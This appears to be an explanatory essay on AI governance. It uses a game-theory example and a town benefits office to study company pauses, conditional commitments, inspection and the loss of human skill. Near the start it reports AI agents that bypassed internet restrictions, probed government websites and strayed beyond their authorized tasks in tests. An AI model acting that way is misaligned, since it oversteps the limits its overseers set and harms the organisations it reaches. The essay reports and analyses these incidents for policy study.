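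OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The paused training used reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and reward, to prepare models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the date the larger run restarted. Six days later, the company began rolling out a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic described its own measures on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and released a new model the next day.

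The September pause was broader. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traced it to the agent that evaded the network restrictions, while the Associated Press connected it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI also made a more serious sacrifice than two weeks without training when it shelved a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized tasks in internal tests.

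The two-country example is consistent with these pauses. In it, automating scores 1 point more than abstaining, whatever the other country does. If some new harm lowers the score for automating by more than 1 point, abstaining becomes the better choice in both cases. A company whose agents break into other organizations faces lawsuits, investigations and the loss of customers, and it bears much of that harm alone. Once it has fixed the fault, the harm decreases and it has reason to resume.

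These pauses are good evidence that companies will stop when their own systems misbehave in public. They are weaker evidence about harms that build up slowly or fall mainly on others, such as the loss of trained benefits officers. Karnofsky predicted in February that no frontier company would pause significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. A few weeks of pausing in August don't refute him, particularly as the companies were responding to specific incidents. The September pause comes closer to doing so, because OpenAI made its end depend on safeguards rather than a date.

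### Commitments that depend on others

Countries A and B could do better if each parliament passed a ban that takes effect only when the other has passed the same one. If B refuses, A's ban never starts, and A ends up at −1, as it would have anyway. If B agrees, both reach 0. Passing the conditional ban can't leave A worse off than refusing it, so voters who would reject a unilateral ban have good reason to accept this one.

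Anthropic's new policy contains commitments of this kind. Anthropic promises to match its competitors' safeguards, and to delay its own development until it does, if it has strong evidence that every developer that has built a highly capable model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. For now, a model counts as highly capable if it can compress two years of recent AI progress into one year. Anthropic also promises to hold back if it has a clear lead, but only until it no longer believes the lead is significant.

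The word "all" makes the first promise fragile. If five competitors each have an independent 0.9 probability of taking adequate care, the probability that all five do is about 0.59. One careless company releases Anthropic from the promise, and would also release any others that copied the wording. Anthropic also has no duty to wait if it lacks strong evidence about its rivals.

Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic's old policy began with strict safeguards and allowed the company to lower them if others didn't follow. The new one begins with looser safeguards and requires stricter ones only if others adopt them or Anthropic is clearly ahead. If all companies wrote policies of the new kind, each could wait indefinitely for the others to move first. A conditional law avoids this because both bans start together.

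Conditional commitments also require rivals who prefer mutual restraint to a race. Karnofsky doubts that rivals in AI have this preference. He rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the industry because some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity. That alone is consistent with the table, where B also gains if only A abstains. But if B would get +0.5 when both countries automate, it would turn down a mutual ban worth 0, and no conditional offer would change that. A would then have to pay B or threaten it with something other than automating.

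### Releasing a country from its promise

Even after both countries adopt a ban, each is tempted to cheat because automating alone is still worth +1. A release clause lets one country resume automation if the other breaks the agreement. This protects the honest country from staying at −2, and the prospect of losing the agreement may deter cheating.

Under the clause, someone must decide whether a breach has occurred. If A can decide this alone, it will be inclined to believe rumours about B whenever its own budget is tight. If false alarms had a 5% chance of ending the agreement each year, it would have only about a 60% chance of lasting ten years, even if neither country ever cheated. A joint commission or an outside court could judge the evidence, but a state that feels threatened may not wait for the ruling.

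It also helps if the release is no larger than the breach. If B raises the system's share of claims from 30% to 35%, A might be allowed to go to 35% too until B returns to the cap. The clause in the second version of Anthropic's policy let the company decide how large its response would be.

Karnofsky recounts that METR, which helped develop these company policies, suggested a further safeguard in 2023. A company that continued because its rivals were taking unacceptable risks would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the exception and that its own work was no longer safe. This would make the exception embarrassing to use, but it would work as a warning only if someone was ready to act on it. Karnofsky came to think that, as long as the evidence of danger stayed ambiguous, a company could invoke such a clause without alarming anyone, and other companies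 would learn that commitments can be scrapped when they become inconvenient.

### Inspection between states

The threat of release deters cheating better the sooner the other country finds out. Suppose B cheats for *k* years before A notices, and both then automate for good. B gains 1 in each of the first *k* years and loses 1 in every later year. If each year counts for δ times as much as the year before it, the gains add up to (1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) and the losses to δᵏ/(1 − δ). B therefore gains nothing overall by cheating as long as δᵏ is at least one half.

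With δ = 0.9, B will keep the agreement only if A would detect cheating within six years. With δ = 0.6, which may be closer to how a government facing an election weighs the future, even two years is too long. The calculation also assumes that A can catch up once it detects the cheating. If a few years' head start in military AI gave B a permanent advantage, fast detection would matter far more. Finally, the calculation assumes that the agreement has no end date. With an end date, a country loses less by cheating as that date approaches. New START, the arms treaty that expired in February 2026, had a final date from the beginning.

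Delegation is harder to inspect than warheads. An inspector can count missiles at a base, but to detect that human control is only nominal, A's inspectors would need B's staffing records and reading times, and they would have to test B's officers on a sample of claims. States might accept this for housing benefit, where little is at stake, but they would be much less willing to let a rival watch how their armies choose targets.

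A verified agreement may therefore have to limit something easier to inspect, such as the computing centres that train and run advanced AI. That would slow the growth of AI capabilities, but it would not settle which decisions people keep, because a country could still hand its courts over to the AI systems it already has.

### Pacing the frontier

On 12 September 2026, less than seven months after his company dropped its pledge, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) summarizes the three steps the essay proposes. AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate how fast it advances, and governments would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own.

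The essay is consistent with the February policy, in which Anthropic rejected pausing alone and called for action by the whole industry. But committing alone to admit evaluators is a far smaller sacrifice than pausing alone, so Anthropic's readiness to make that commitment is little evidence of whether it would slow down. Admitting evaluators would be useful mainly because it could supply the evidence that conditional commitments depend on. Anthropic can promise to match its rivals' safeguards only if it knows what they are, and its rivals need the same information about Anthropic.

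Altman agreed with Amodei and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote, "Dario is right", but that is not a commitment. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Later that month, President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

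Evaluators can make a difference only if they are free to publish what they find and companies accept them even when the findings are bad for business. The redactions in METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic show how hard this is. A rival deciding whether to slow down would want to see the evidence that Anthropic withheld.

To coordinate the pace, the companies would also have to agree on what to measure and include everyone near the frontier, or any company that stayed out would gain what the others gave up. An agreement among competitors to slow down might also break competition law unless a government approved it. Altman's promise covers the evaluators, and Zuckerberg's reply suggests that Meta would not join a common slowdown. Even if every American company joined, they would have the same worry about companies abroad. The American government would have to negotiate with other countries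 on their behalf, and it has said it doesn't want to slow down.

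## How economic dependence makes renewal automatic

Even a town with no rivals can become practically unable to give up its automated office. Once the system decides every claim, some officers leave for other jobs, those who stay get out of practice, and the council spends the savings. Voters keep the right to refuse renewal, but doing so becomes harder and more expensive every year.

The *reversal cost* is the cost of returning an automated function to people. In the voting examples so far, the benefits office could go back to officers at no cost. Suppose instead that going back costs each group 0.3 for every year since people last did the work, to cover recruitment, training and beginners' mistakes. Keeping all three steps still costs each group 1.

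| Years since people did the work | Cost of keeping the system | Cost of going back | Renewal vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | fails 3–0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 | fails 3–0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.2 | passes 3–0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.5 | passes 3–0 |

The two costs are equal after 1 ÷ 0.3 years, or three years and four months. In general, if keeping the system costs *L* and the reversal cost grows by *r* a year, people will refuse renewal only during the first *L*/*r* years, so the first vote has to come before then. If it comes after five years, everyone will vote yes, even though they like the office no better than they did at three years, when they would all have voted no. They would be right to vote yes, because by then going back would cost them more than keeping the office.

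Dependence keeps growing after a renewal. With a vote every two years, the loss from refusing is 0.6 at the first vote and 1.2 at the second, so only the first offers a real choice. If the council attaches the first renewal to the budget and it passes, the second vote is a formality. Annual votes would give people three real chances to refuse. Postponing a vote from year three to year four also reverses the result, even if nobody changes their mind.

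Suppose the office instead automates sorting now, recommendation in two years and decision in four, and each step adds 0.1 a year to the reversal cost from then on. The reversal cost is 0.1 × (5 + 3 + 1) = 0.9 in year five and 0.1 × (6 + 4 + 2) = 1.2 in year six. A common expiry date would therefore still end the package in year five, but not in year six.

Voters who look beyond the next term have longer before renewal becomes automatic. If keeping the system costs 1 after every renewal, paying 1.5 to end it in year five avoids a loss of 2 over the next two terms. The steady increase of 0.3 a year is also a simplification. The real cost of ending the system probably jumps when the last person who can train others retires, and a council may not notice when that happens.

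### Savings that people come to rely on

The office needs 42 officers to decide its 100,000 claims a year. If it stops hiring and one officer in seven leaves each year, about 26 remain after three years, 19 after five and nine after ten. The decline would usually be faster, because an office that automates to save money will seldom keep paying people it doesn't need.

If each officer costs $50,000 a year and the system costs $600,000, automation saves $1.5 million a year. The saving is a windfall at first, but a few years later it may be funding two nurseries and a lower local tax. Refusing renewal then means closing the nurseries or raising the tax, as well as paying to train officers. Parents who dislike the automated office may vote to keep it so that the nurseries stay open.

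A good system creates the same dependence. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a Swedish trial in which AI support for breast screening raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the work of reading the scans by 44%. A screening service that reduced its staff to match would have to increase its reading capacity by about 79% to go back to working without AI. Those results give it no reason to go back, but if a later version of the software performed worse, the service would need people it no longer had.

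The people who gain from automation also have more reason to organize than the people it harms. The vendor would lose $600,000 a year if renewal failed, so spending $100,000 on a campaign makes sense. A claimant who loses a few hours to a wrongful refusal is unlikely to campaign. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake.

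In 2001 the US Congress passed large income tax cuts that would expire at the end of 2010. It extended them for two years, and in January 2013 it made most of them permanent for all but the highest earners. By then, letting them expire would have raised taxes on most households, which neither party wanted. Some members also thought the lower rates were good policy, so dependence doesn't fully explain the outcome. But Congress could have restored the old rates without retraining anyone, which suggests that budgets and beneficiaries can make renewal very likely even where no skill is lost.

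People can also stop doing a task themselves before a legislature next reviews its delegation to AI. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. That whole change could have happened between two reviews on a two-year renewal cycle. The figure is the company's own, and it doesn't show that its engineers can no longer program. Still, a company that sets its deadlines around Claude's output would miss them if its engineers had to write all the code themselves.

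### Whether unaided skill fades

Some of the most direct evidence on how AI use affects skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared how doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI before and after the centres introduced it in late 2021.

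The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the tool arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In roughly the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did with the tool switched off. This was a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

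Fortune (2025) reports that lead researcher Marcin Romańczyk called the result a surprise and thought overreliance on the tool was partly responsible. It also mentions earlier evidence of overreliance on automation in aviation. The study was observational, so the decline may have other causes. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations after introducing the tool, with or without its use, compared with 795 before. Different patients or a heavier workload could account for some of the decline. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone caused it.

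In the same study, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the tool switched on, which was still below the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier. The tool may have made up for only part of the skill they had lost, or something besides the tool may have changed. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap was small enough to be chance.

A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of an AI tool. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using the tool and 27.2% after. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but most of this increase disappeared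 once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination.

The two results are compatible. The Polish doctors were still using the tool on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest the loss may fade once the tool is gone. Their trial could also have missed a modest loss, partly because three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Sánchez treats the Polish finding as a signal from a single study, which doesn't establish how large or lasting such effects are.

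Neither study shows how quickly delegation becomes harder to reverse in a benefits office. The doctors all kept doing colonoscopies by hand, and the tool only helped them notice abnormalities. An officer who hasn't decided a claim for five years has lost much more practice, and her knowledge of the rules will also be out of date.

### When a state needs fewer people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, apply a similar concern to whole societies. They first set out the argument in January 2025, as an alternative to scenarios in which AI systems seize control abruptly. It has roughly four parts:

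1. Economies and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and economies and states also depend on human work. Governments, for instance, need workers' taxes, officials to carry out policies, and soldiers who might refuse an order.
2. AI can replace this work gradually, wherever it is cheaper or better than people.
3. Governments and companies then have less reason to respond to what people want. Deliberate control weakens too, because people without wages have little to spend and officials who might have resisted a bad order are gone.
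4. Changes in one area speed up changes in others. Companies that no longer need many workers can use their wealth to obtain laws that favour further automation.

People might eventually lose their influence over what happens to them and be unable to recover it, even if no AI system ever rebelled.

Automating a benefits office reduces the leverage its officers have when they strike. If the office's 42 officers stop work, payments stop, and the council has to negotiate within days. If the office is automated and its last nine officers stop work, most claimants won't notice. The council can ignore them, even though they have the same rights to strike and vote as the 42.

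Political scientists have similarly argued that a government that lives on oil money, and doesn't need its people's taxes, has less reason to listen to them. Norway is an exception, because it was a well-established democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Institutions that people build while a government still needs their taxes can apparently outlast that need, at least when voters already control the state that receives the oil money.

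Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one include only feedback that makes matters worse. They show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although new technologies have often provoked conflict. People form movements and countermovements, and expecting a change can cause an upheaval before the change arrives. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly asks why people couldn't deal with the problems as they emerge.

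This is a serious criticism, particularly where automation eliminates many jobs at once. Officers who expect to lose their jobs will protest early, while the council still needs them. One reply is that opponents need the means to act as well as the will. In year five of the example, all three groups know that the office harms them and nobody defends it, yet they renew it because refusing would leave them worse off. Dealing with problems as they emerge works only if they do so during the first three years and four months. If a system's share of claims grows by a tenth of a percentage point a week, it may provoke no protest in that time.

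*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that handing decisions to AI could be good if the AI is aligned, meaning that it reliably does what people intend. The paper argues that people are selfish and often incompetent, so refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. A council may well decide that this is true of housing benefit. But this definition of "aligned" doesn't specify whose intentions the AI should follow. Most AI systems will work for agencies and companies, and a system that does what its vendor wants may serve claimants badly.

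Delegation doesn't by itself disempower people. They may keep effective decision rights, ways of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* A council can check for each of these. The devices in earlier sections mostly protect decision rights and institutions. Keeping the ability to replace the system takes money and people every year.

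### The price of being able to refuse

The simplest remedy is to keep nine officers, enough to take over all 20,000 new claims. They would cost $450,000 a year, or 30% of what automation saves. If keeping them slowed the growth of the reversal cost from 0.3 to 0.1 a year, voters could refuse renewal for about ten years instead of just over three. The officers would have to decide real claims to stay in practice, and some would have to train recruits. If they only signed the system's recommendations, they would cost the same but preserve very little of the ability to decide claims without it.

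Scheduled periods of manual work can spread the skill more widely. The council might move its 42 officers to other departments and bring them all back for one month a year. Processing the roughly 8,300 claims that arrive in that month would take each officer about 132 hours, close to a full month's work. Their salaries for the month would total $175,000, less than the cost of keeping nine officers all year. But every other department would lose its former benefits officers in the same month, and each department head would have a good reason to ask for an exception.

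The colonoscopy studies give a reason to schedule manual work in long blocks. Unaided detection fell at the Polish centres, which already alternated between days with the tool and days without it. The Norwegian doctors stopped using the tool for months, and their detection rates did not fall. Two small studies of one medical procedure can't settle the question, but they suggest that one manual day a week may be a poor way to maintain a skill.

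A council could also suspend the system shortly before a renewal vote, so that voters see what going back involves instead of relying on the vendor's estimate. With only nine officers, who can decide 1,800 claims a month, a full suspension would leave about 6,500 claimants waiting after one month. Suspending the system for new claims alone is feasible, since only about 1,670 arrive each month.

Even a limited suspension can mislead voters. Officers will be slowest in the first weeks, so a short trial makes going back look harder than it would be after a year. A council that wanted renewal could also understaff the trial, and one that wanted to end automation could hire temporary experts. Someone independent would need to run the trial, and claimants would need to know about possible delays in advance.

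Shorter intervals between votes are more expensive than they look. They mainly take up the council's time, but they also limit which contracts the office can sign. If a vendor charges $600,000 a year for a one-year contract and $480,000 a year for a five-year one, annual votes with a real option to refuse cost the town up to $120,000 a year in lost discounts. Frequent votes can also become routine, especially if nothing happens when a deadline passes, as when Congress keeps funding programs whose authorizations have expired. No interval helps once a town has lost the capacity to refuse. After ten years of full automation, even weekly votes would all lead to renewal.

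### Why rivals cut the reserve first

All these remedies cost money now in return for an option that people may never use. A council with a tight budget can dismiss the nine officers, skip the manual month or sign the five-year contract without any immediate effect on claimants. None of these decisions looks like a vote to make automation permanent. If a simple majority can make them, the entrenched rules about renewal may remain in force while the ability to refuse renewal disappears.

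Competition adds to this pressure. Once countries A and B have both automated, A's voters won't go back alone, because that would take them from −1 to −2 even before the reversal cost. They therefore see a reserve of trained officers as a waste of money, and cutting it lets A lower its taxes a little further. B's voters can reason the same way.

But both countries need their reserves for a joint ban. Such a ban would take each group from −1 to 0, a gain of 1 before subtracting the reversal cost. After three years the net gain is still 0.1, so both countries would sign. After five years the ban would leave every group 0.5 worse off, so neither would sign, even with perfect inspection and complete trust. If only A has dismissed its officers, A's refusal also denies B the ban.

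An AI company that writes most of its code with its own models loses more by pausing their use than one whose engineers still write most of their code themselves. The more dependent company could ask some teams to work without AI for part of the year, but a competitor that didn't would release products sooner.

A and B could agree to keep reserves before they agree on a ban. Each would promise to employ at least nine officers who regularly decide claims, and to let the other country test them on a sample of claims. The promise costs both countries the same, so neither gains an advantage by keeping it. Inspectors would find it much easier to count and test nine officers than to find out who really decides 100,000 claims. States would still be slower to accept such tests in their armies.
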